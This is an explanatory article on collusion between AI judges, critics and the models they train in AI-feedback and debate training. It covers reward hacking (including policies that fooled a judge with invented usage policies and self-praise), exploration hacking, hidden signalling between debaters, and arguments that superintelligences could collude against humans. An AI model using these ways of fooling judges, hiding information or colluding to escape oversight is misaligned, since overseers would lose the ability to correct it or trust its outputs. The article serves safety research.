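# Collusion between AI judges and the models they train, in debate and AI-feedback training

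## AI systems as the source of training rewards, and what collusion means there

In AI training, collusion is the failure of a judge or an opponent to act as a check on the model it should be assessing. The problem arises because developers now train large language models (programs that write text one small piece, or token, at a time) partly on rewards from other AI systems. Training makes the outputs that earn higher rewards more common. If the system giving the rewards scores bad work too leniently, for whatever reason, the model produces more bad work while the training log looks fine.

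### How a reward changes a model

The model in training is called the *policy*. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version that is now common. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an update shifts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers per prompt and ran up to 1,200 updates in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

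"Better" here means better than the other answers to the same prompt. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the average reward of all $G$ answers in the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Many implementations, including Liu and colleagues', also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

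If a judge accepts one wrong answer, training can reinforce that attempt as strongly as a correct one. Suppose a policy is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 40, but an easy mistake is to subtract the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5 and get 30, which removes the ten multiples of 10 twice. The policy tries eight times, answering 40 three times and 30 five times, and the judge gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. With an accurate judge, the average reward is 0.375, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. If the judge also accepts one of the 30s, the average rises to 0.5, and both that answer and each right answer have an advantage of +0.5.

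Only reward differences within the group affect training. If the judge accepts all eight answers, every advantage is zero, which wastes the prompt but does not teach the policy the mistake. A judge does damage when it is lenient towards some wrong answers and not others.

### From human raters to AI judges

For a sum like this, a program can compare the final answer with a reference, which gives a *verifiable reward* without an AI judge. Essays, advice and most research have no answer key. The older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this as replacing $\mathbb{P}_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers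 answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ given the prompt $x$, with an AI's probability $\mathbb{P}_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. The main question is then how well the AI's probability substitutes for the human one.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced the term RLAIF and described how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harms. Lambert explains that the method had two stages. In the first, a model used written principles, the "constitution", to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then learned from the rewrites. In the second, a model used a principle to pick the better of two answers, and its choices supplied the preference data. Anthropic wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and to avoid collecting new human labels every time it changed the objective.

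Cost was another major reason AI feedback spread. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI preference label cost about \$0.06 and a human one \$0.67, excluding expenses such as training the annotators. Lambert's figures for 2026 show a wider gap, with a piece of human preference data costing a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and AI feedback costing less than a cent.

Human rating is limited by reading speed as well as money. A model working as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, can produce millions of tokens in a single attempt at a task, and no person can read that in time for the next update. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give this as one reason for using AI judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post. They expect today's AI systems to provide the reward signal for training the next generation, while people design the rules and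 audit the results instead of rating outputs. Part of this is already happening. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses the training of recent OpenAI models, in which language models acting as graders read transcripts and produced scores that fed into the reward.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that AI preference data is less noisy than human data but more biased. Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but systematic mistakes don't, and a policy that tries many answers to many prompts has many chances to find them.

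### Three ways to attach a judge

A *reward model* is a network that developers fit to a large set of preferences so that it outputs a single score for any answer. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ as $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Developers fit $r$ so that these probabilities match the recorded choices. If an AI made those choices, the reward model learns the AI's preferences and keeps them until somebody refits it.

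A *prompted judge* is a general language model, used without fitting, that reads each answer along with instructions and returns a verdict during training. The instructions may include a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition: there must be exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and the language should be engaging. A judge has much more room for error in deciding whether the language is engaging than in counting the artefacts.

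A language model may give different verdicts on the same answer, so developers may sample it more than once. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which the Google DeepMind post summarises, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave 0.75. They used a *frozen judge*, whose weights stayed fixed while the policy trained. Averaging the votes reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency but does not correct a mistake it makes every time.

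*Debate training* adds a critic, which argues against the answer a generator proposes. The judge divides a reward of 1 between them, so if the generator gets 0.75, the critic gets 0.25. The critic is meant to find flaws that the judge would miss alone. The reward therefore depends on the critic's effort as well as the judge's skill, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that even in theory debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win.

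### Four failures under one name

In the earlier example, the judge accepted a wrong answer, 30. A record of the episode would show a faulty solution and an approving verdict, which could have at least four different causes that people have called "collusion". These causes need separating because their remedies differ. For instance, a more capable judge may help against deception, but not if the judge already sees the mistake and approves the answer anyway.

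In *reward hacking*, the model exploits the judge without the judge's cooperation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines it as finding ways to get high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome, and describes efforts to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders. The solution that ends in 30 might claim that an independent check has confirmed the result, or it might imitate the judge's own voice, which the policy in Kenton and colleagues' judge-only runs learned to do. A direct test is to delete the suspicious passage and score the answer again. If the score drops sharply, the passage was responsible for the high score.

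Liu and colleagues had a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, label answers, and they trained smaller judges on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller judges while the strong model scored the policies' answers independently. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising after the strong model's score had begun to fall, which is the usual sign of reward hacking.

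A high rating from a strong model is only weak evidence that a policy has not learned to exploit its judge. gpt-oss-120b gave very high ratings to policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, but these policies had learned to deceive it. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added a self-assessment praising the refusal. A small policy trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini-2.0-flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, so the attack also worked on a second judge. However, the two judges are not fully independent, since both come from OpenAI.

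The judge may also accept 30 without being deceived, because the answer resembles what it would have written itself. A judge's bias towards its own outputs is called *self-preference*, and a bias towards those of related models, such as models from the same developer, is called *family preference*. Unlike a learned trick, these biases can be present before training starts. One test is to have an unrelated model restate the faulty solution in its own words, keeping the error, and see whether the score drops. Another is to give the original solution to an unrelated judge. If the first judge accepts every version, it may be making the same subtraction mistake itself, which would be a shared blind spot rather than a preference for related models.

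The advantage formula limits the effect of family preference. All eight answers come from the same policy, so if the judge adds the same bonus to each, the bonus also raises the average and cancels when the average is subtracted. Family preference affects the update only when some answers sound more like the judge than others do. It is less constrained in the preference data used to train a reward model, where the competing answers may come from different developers' models.

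In economics, *tacit collusion* is when firms keep prices high without agreeing to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, treats this case as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted towards collusion. It also cautions that most work on AI collusion is speculative or confined to simple settings, and asks which schemes for overseeing AI would be most vulnerable to collusion.

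Among judges, the equivalent is mutual leniency produced by the incentives. If a reviewer's own reward depends on the outcome, and the work it reviews is usually right, then approving without checking will usually be rewarded. *PROVE* (2026), a study of language models that can accept each other's work without evidence, concludes that such collusion "is not a malfunction of the model", since unsupported acceptance earns the most reward in its game. On this account, the judge accepts the answer 30 because it did not check. A planted error can distinguish this from reward hacking. A judge that has stopped checking will accept a bare answer of 3,000, which is more numbers than the question covers, while a judge that had been fooled by a clever argument should still reject it. Another test is to reward checking and see whether the leniency goes away.

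Freezing the judge's weights removes one route to tacit collusion but perhaps not all, because the agents in *PROVE* drifted into collusion through feedback and private reflections that accumulated in the text they were working from. In debate, the corresponding worry is that the critic learns to concede. Kenton and colleagues saw the opposite. Their critic conceded often early in training and rarely later, as one would expect when every concession lowers its reward.

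In *deliberate collusion*, the judge works out that the answer is 40 but passes 30 anyway, because it favours the policy or shares its goal. A natural test is to keep the solution fixed and vary what the judge knows about its author or about the consequences of a low score. If the same judge rejects an anonymous 30 and accepts the labelled one, it can evidently find the error, but a label might also sway a judge that never looked closely. Better evidence is reasoning in which the judge identifies the double subtraction and then approves the answer regardless. The absence of such reasoning doesn't rule out deliberate collusion, which is the hardest of the four to exclude, because a judge could leave its reasons unwritten or behave well when it recognises a test.

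### Errors in training and errors in deployment

A judge can also screen a finished model's outputs before they reach anyone. If it accepts a wrong answer, that answer gets out, but the model's weights don't change. In training, accepting a wrong answer updates the weights so that the model writes that kind of answer more often. The judge then sees more of them, and if it keeps accepting them, each round strengthens the tendency. Where no answer key exists, the developer cannot see this from the reward curve. Kenton and colleagues point out that in such domains nobody can tell when reward hacking starts or which saved version of the model to keep.

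The habit may also spread beyond the task where the model learned it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a coding agent that finds it can edit the tests meant to check its program. They worry that if training rewards this often enough, the agent could come to act more generally as though the ends justify the means. They do not test for this in their own experiments, which use mathematics problems, but Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study that observed reward hacking leading to wider misalignment.

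A model trained with debate is not automatically checked by a critic after release. In Google DeepMind's scheme, the developer discards the critic and keeps only the generator's first response, so a flaw that got past both the critic and the judge remains in the released model. If that model later judges its successor, it may pass the flaw on.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that collusion is easier to prevent in training than in a control setting, where the developer already suspects that the models are misaligned. Two such models could easily collude in a debate to fool the judge. Training, they argue, can start from models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and can then reward them so that colluding gives them no advantage at any step. This works only if the starting models are not already too misaligned, which is harder to assume when earlier AI judges, with errors of their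 own, helped to train them.

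## The 2018 debate game: why opponents should not cooperate

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's plan to remove the incentive to collude goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). That paper, from OpenAI, proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human supervisor to judge directly. Two systems argue about the answer in front of a judge, and the winner gets a reward. The method fails if the debaters do better by helping each other.

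### How the game works

Both players see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing the player who said the most useful true thing. Each player tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one player's win is the other's loss. After training, the opening answer is enough without a debate, as in Google DeepMind's later scheme.

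Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected human time to run short, so even their original plan would have left most of the judging to a model trained to predict the human's verdicts.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the last point in dispute and doesn't need to know about passports beforehand. If Alice switched to Hawaii instead of defending Alaska, she should lose, because Bali was already a good enough reply to her first answer.

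The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a player who lies should expect to lose to an opponent who points out the lie, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that both players are honest in every *Nash equilibrium* of the game, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own. They present the claim as something to test, and expect whether it holds to depend on the judge and the subject.

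A mathematical example shows how much debate might help a weak judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count them all, so Alice must also say how many primes fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half the same way, Bob picks again, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge can test. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that perfect play before a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

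This works only if Bob picks a false count. If he picks a true one, or accepts Alice's total at the start, the judge never reaches the mistake. The theorem assumes that Bob plays to win, so it can't be used to explain why he would play to win.

The proposal's only experiment doesn't explain why opponents should not cooperate either. Two players saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, could not see. Each player claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to support their claims. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels revealed in a debate. However, the researchers assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. A search program then chose each player's pixels in order to win, so neither player had the option of helping the other.

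### What the original proposal says about cooperation

Irving and colleagues discuss collusion when they consider making the game less competitive. They admit that training a powerful AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, but they reject softening the contest by rewarding both players whenever both behave honestly. Their reason is that nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply in advance, so the players could tell lies that fit together and both collect the reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns more generally that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain a reason to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

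Agreement between debaters is not itself a sign of collusion. In a school debate, somebody has to defend the weaker side, but here both players may give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage because no player has to lie. If both say Bali, the judge can't tell from the agreement alone whether Bali is the best choice or Bob has noticed a problem and kept quiet, so the judge has to rely on Bob's incentive to speak up.

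Honest players could also become bad critics without any cooperation. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both players learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a player that starts lying again. Training against a pool of older opponents may help, but Irving and colleagues don't consider it guaranteed to work.

"AI safety via debate" also considers a player that hacks the software running the debate so that both players win forever. It notes that the opponent could win by reporting the attempt. But a successful hack would mean the game was no longer zero-sum, because an opponent who reported it would win one debate and give up an unlimited number of shared victories later.

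### Why a fixed total gives opponents nothing to share

In the version with a generator and a critic, if the generator's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$, so

$$u_G + u_C = r + (1-r) = 1.$$

If the generator and critic make a deal that raises the generator's expected share by $\delta$, the critic's expected reward falls by $\delta$. No deal can make both better off, whether it involves a secret signal, a coin toss or a promise, because their rewards add up to the same total in every outcome. This is called a *constant-sum game*. Irving and colleagues use a zero-sum version, in which one player scores $a$, between −1 and 1, and the other scores $-a$, but the two versions are equivalent after rescaling the scores and adding a constant. Later formal work has kept this structure, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still defines debate as a two-player zero-sum game.

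Repeated play often makes cooperation possible in other games. Petrol stations, for instance, all earn more from high prices than from a price war, but debaters have no such surplus to share. Over $T$ debates the rewards are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t) = T,$$

whatever the players do. They could take turns letting each other win, but together they would earn no more than by fighting every time, provided they value later wins equally. Irving and colleagues conclude that players who remember earlier debates still have no reason to change their strategy, since a player can do at least as well by treating each debate separately.

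This result is about incentives, which a system in training may not have worked out. We also need to check that the training update pushes the critic in the right direction.

### What the update rewards

Suppose the generator's answer is wrong, and the judge votes eight times on each debate. If the critic concedes, 7 of the 8 votes go to the generator, which leaves the critic with a reward of 0.125. If the critic attacks the mistake, only 2 votes go to the generator and the critic gets 0.75. With one sample of each response, the critic's average reward is 0.4375, so the advantages are

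$$A_{\text{concede}} = 0.125 - 0.4375 = -0.3125, \qquad A_{\text{attack}} = 0.75 - 0.4375 = +0.3125.$$

The update makes attacks more likely and concessions less likely.

A critic that attacks also improves the generator's training. Suppose that, under attack, a correct answer wins 6 of 8 votes and a wrong answer wins 2. The generator's rewards are then 0.75 and 0.25. Relative to the mean of 0.5, the advantages are +0.25 and −0.25, so training favors the correct answer. If the critic always concedes and each answer gets 7 votes, both advantages are zero and training favors neither answer.

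Irving and colleagues recommend *self-play*, in which one set of weights plays both roles, because it keeps the players equally strong. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies he couldn't refute. It might seem that a model playing against itself would have no reason to attack, since it loses in one role whatever it gains in the other. But the update treats the text from each role separately. In simplified form it is

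$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer}) + A_C\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{criticism}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the shared weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model writes the text, given what it has read so far. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more likely. The critic's advantage $A_C$ multiplies only the term for the criticism. The generator's loss enters through $A_G$, which affects the answer. Training therefore favours attack even though both roles use the same weights, as long as each role gets credit for its own reward.

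Irving and colleagues take similar care with a more radical proposal, letting each player read the other's *activations*, the numbers computed inside the network as it generates text. This should make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not always easy to refute in front of the judge. They specify that training must treat the opponent's activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise the update could change Alice's internal computations in ways that manipulate Bob, and his moves would no longer be independent of her reward.

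Role-wise credit can reinforce only behavior that the critic tries. If both samples had been concessions, both rewards would have been 0.125, so both advantages would have been zero. A model could therefore avoid learning to attack by deliberately never attacking, even though attacking would have earned a higher reward. This tactic is called *exploration hacking*.

### How the guard can fail

Small changes to the rewards can stop the game from being constant-sum. If a draw gives each player 0.5, the total is still 1, and the critic in the example, which expects 0.75 from attacking, has no reason to accept a draw. But if a draw gives each player 0.8, the total rises to 1.6, and the critic does better by agreeing to a draw than by exposing the error.

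Penalties that fall on both players have a similar effect. A developer might penalize long debates to save computing time. Suppose the generator's answer is always wrong, and each player loses 0.1 reward whenever the critic attacks. Two players alternate between generator and critic, and each has a fixed policy as critic. With the vote counts above, a player's average reward is as follows.

| Policies as critic | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 each |
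|---|---:|---:|
| Both attack | 0.5000 | 0.4000 |
| Both concede | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| This player attacks, the other concedes | 0.8125 | 0.7625 |
| This player concedes, the other attacks | 0.1875 | 0.1375 |

Mutual leniency and mutual attack earn the same without the penalty, but with it mutual leniency earns each player 0.1 more. The game then becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both players would gain from cooperating but each has an incentive to defect. Attacking still earns more in any single debate, so ordinary role-wise training on separate debates would still favour it. Players might learn to be lenient if they remembered past debates and could retaliate against attacks.

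The penalty does more damage if the developer also credits both roles with the total reward. Without a penalty, the total is 1 whether the critic attacks or concedes, so both advantages are zero and the critic learns nothing from the verdict. With the penalty, the total is 1 for a concession and 0.8 for an attack. The average is 0.9, so the concession has an advantage of +0.1 and the attack −0.1, and the same update now trains the critic to concede. If each role were credited only with its own reward, an attack would still earn 0.65 and a concession 0.125, so the penalty alone would not train the critic to concede.

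Even if the debaters' rewards always add up to the same total, this only discourages them from cooperating with each other, not with the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggests that a debater might bribe or threaten the judge. The debater wouldn't need to be able to carry out the promise or threat, as long as the judge believed it.

The derivation also assumes that the players care only about their rewards. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), a short theoretical paper, analyzes the case where they also care slightly about something else. The debaters all know the correct answer and state their answers in turn. If they agree, there is no debate and the human must accept their answer. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds. One debater, picked at random from those who gave the winning answer,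 receives 1. Every debater also receives $\varepsilon$ if the human is right. A negative $\varepsilon$ means the debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong.

Suppose there are two possible answers, the evidence for the true one is slightly stronger, and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Then an even number of debaters will all tell the truth, and an odd number will all lie. The larger camp wins because it presents more evidence, and the truth wins a tie. With three debaters, suppose the first tells the truth and the second lies. The third then decides which side wins and shares the prize with one other debater either way, so its slight preference for the human to be wrong makes it lie. The second can foresee this, and it would rather get half the prize by lying than the one third it would get if all three told the truth. The first foresees both moves, so it lies as well.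 If instead the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right, an odd number will all tell the truth and an even number will all lie.

Two debaters are safer than three when the truth is easier to support. Sornwanee's theorem covers preferences worth less than a quarter of a win. To see what happens with stronger preferences, suppose the first debater lies. The second can tell the truth and win outright, which is worth $1+\varepsilon$, or repeat the lie and be selected half the time, which is worth 0.5. Exposing the lie is better if $\varepsilon$ is above −0.5. Below that, both lie and the human never sees a debate. Competition can therefore keep debaters honest even if they are somewhat hostile to the judge, but not if deceiving the judge is worth more to them than half a win. Real models may reason less perfectly than these debaters, which could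 make them either more or less honest than the theorem predicts.

A debater can pursue some outside aims without giving up any wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that pursues a hidden objective while still winning at an acceptable rate. In its model, the debater reports a series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any that are inaccurate. The verifier tolerates small errors, so the debater can shift each probability slightly to reveal information about an unrelated question. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a persistent bias, which limits how much the debater can reveal this way but doesn't prevent it. They focus on what reaches the verifier, but the opponent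 reads the same reports, so two debaters with a common aim could in principle signal to each other in the same way.

### Would more capable systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that any scheme for setting AI systems against each other would stop working as the systems became more capable. Sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about each other's code, or about what that code was likely to be, and see that they would all gain by cooperating. Humans couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expected twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

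In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs molecular machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, both gain by deceiving the humans. Yudkowsky says human-level systems cannot do this kind of verification. He also gives a version that needs less theory. The designer hides a new AI inside the design and builds it so that the checker can see it would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

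The constant-sum derivation does not refute this argument, because the prize lies outside the debate. Suppose each AI values controlling the whole universe at 1 and controlling none of it at 0. If humans remain in control, the AIs' combined value is 0. If the AIs deceive the humans and divide the universe equally, each gets 0.5, for a total of 1. A reward of 0.75 for exposing a lie would have to compete with a share of the universe.

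Eric Drexler published a reply later in 2022. He accepted that some groups of AI systems would collude but denied that every group must. A developer needs only one arrangement that works, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers behind the debate proposal, had written in 2015 that the case for robust collusion depended on many unstated assumptions. Drexler said he had still not seen anyone set them out.

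Drexler argues that developers can design against collusion. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, remember past decisions and understand their situation. Using many systems with different training, knowledge and goals makes it harder, especially when one defector can ruin the plan. Developers can also restrict what passes between the systems, ask each question without any history, and have several unrelated critics examine the same answer. He thinks they would often want such arrangements anyway, because varied critics find more mistakes. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement adapted from his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, discusses what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested AI.

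Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the demand for an explicit proof. He replied that if all twenty systems would do better by cooperating, it is hubris for much less intelligent humans to assume that the systems won't find a way. He accepted that two AIs with exactly opposed goals might be different, since at least one could then have a reason to betray the other. But he thought creating such a pair would require far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide.

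That exception matters for debate, which gives the players exactly opposed rewards. Opposed rewards are easy to specify, but it is harder to know whether training on them produces opposed goals. A system could instead learn to win debates while having a different goal, and the players might then share an interest that is not part of the reward formula.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a later essay on Yudkowsky's side, argues that misaligned systems could ally against humans for ordinary reasons, as rivals often do against a common threat. It treats code inspection and special theories of rational choice as plausible but unnecessary routes to cooperation. The argument still assumes that the systems can find partners and trust them enough to take the risk. Greater intelligence may help with that, but it also makes the other party harder to predict,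 so coordination may not become easier when both sides improve.

The 2018 game meets only some of Drexler's conditions. One honest critic can expose a lie, and the debates can be independent. But there are only two players, each reads everything the other writes, and under self-play they are copies of the same model. Drexler said that developers would need to consider collusion between copies carefully and should, for some purposes, treat several copies as a single source of information. Two copies that care only about their own wins are still opponents, but if they care about some outcome in the world, they probably care about the same one. One can therefore accept Drexler's argument for a large and varied group of critics and still expect two superintelligent debaters to collude.

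The disagreement is narrower for weaker systems. Yudkowsky told Drexler he could believe that some relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but he doubted that anyone could do enough with them before stronger ones arrived. Drexler thought the weaker systems could help design and test defences in time.

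## The 2025 debate safety case: what training has to rule out

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting a model trained by debate. It was written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting here is hypothetical: an AI agent does research inside an AI company. Developers send it a question, it works for about twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or a rigged experiment that misleads the company's safety research.

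### Four claims, and how collusion would break them

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the players to an approximate *global equilibrium*, where neither could earn much more by switching to any other policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong only a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, $\varepsilon$, after deployment, because debate training continues.
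4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues want a proof that good players exist within realistic computing limits, and signs that further training brings little improvement. Colluding debaters could produce those signs. If the critic always concedes, rewards stop changing and training appears to have converged, even though the critic could earn more by attacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an *exploration guarantee* as well, which is evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. They don't know how to get one and call this a major gap. In his talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau says that showing convergence essentially means blocking exploration hacking.

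The second claim compares debate with an imaginary process that would follow every argument and counterargument to the end and have a judge check every branch. The developer would need to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this exhaustive process, and argue that the exhaustive process finds the truth. The weak point is the judge, which in the sketch is a model that imitates human judges. It might misrepresent them on purpose, in collusion with the agent. An exploration guarantee for the debaters would not reveal this, because a critic loses nothing by withholding a true criticism that the judge would ignore.

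Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but are unsure this will work for very capable judges. In the comments on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one of the researchers admits that the sketch contains little about collusion between debaters and the judge. However, the judge could be much less capable than the debaters, and perhaps incapable of exploration hacking.

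For the third claim, the developer keeps running debates on the agent's answers and actions after deployment and regularly updates the weights. This corrects ordinary drift, but colluding debaters would leave the same errors uncorrected after deployment as before. The sketch also has a trained checker debate each finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If one debate passes a sabotaged paper 10% of the time, three independent debates will all pass it 0.1% of the time, but three debates between the same colluding players could pass it every time.

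The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions in one run. If errors occur independently, the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth has the same average error rate. UK AISI's research agenda raises the problem that learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, whereas an advanced model might control them strategically. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre to keep runs from coordinating. They concede that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

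### Prover-estimator debate

A critic that tries to win may still be unable to. In the 2018 game of counting primes, Bob beats a false total by picking a half of the range where Alice's count is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described *obfuscated arguments*, which would leave Bob unable to find the wrong half. Both players know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can locate it with realistic computing power.

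Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both players that the number is not prime, but it doesn't give the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims is false. To refute her, Bob would have to find a factor, and widely used encryption depends on how hard that is.

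*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras with three later co-authors, changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities that they are true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. At the last level, the judge checks one claim directly. Alice scores

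$$a\,(z-\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is Bob's probability, $z$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and $a$ is +1 if she called his estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if she accepted it. Bob scores the negative of this. At earlier levels the same formula checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit his previous estimate, with smaller stakes.

To see why this helps, suppose there are ten ranges, all equally likely to contain the factor, and the judge can check one. Bob gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability of 0.9. If she picks one and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time:

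$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Calling it too high also earns her nothing on average. Bob knows that exactly one subclaim is false, so he can still say that her overall argument fails. He no longer needs to find the flaw, as long as Alice can't find it either.

This makes the debate harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore needs arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, reversing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. For a proof with ten essential steps, $\rho$ is 10. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

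### Does the guarantee survive players that do not try to win?

Let $V$ be Alice's total score and $d$ the depth of the debate. If she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, an honest strategy gives her, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}} \quad \text{against every Bob.}$$

For any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, the theorem also promises that

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta \quad \text{against some Bob,}$$

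where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. An honest Alice is therefore safe from a lazy or malicious Bob. A dishonest Alice loses out only if Bob plays well. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, not that training will produce him. The proof builds him with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, which nobody could run in practice.

Under the scoring rules, a cooperative Bob could let Alice earn exactly the same total for a false answer as an honest Alice earns against an honest Bob. Alice gives the false answer, and Bob says he is certain it is true. Agreement with his first estimate earns her an opening reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. She then accepts all his later estimates, so $a=0$ at every level and the judge's final check changes neither score. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose using Alice's average score to tell whether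 training has succeeded, but this pair would pass that test.

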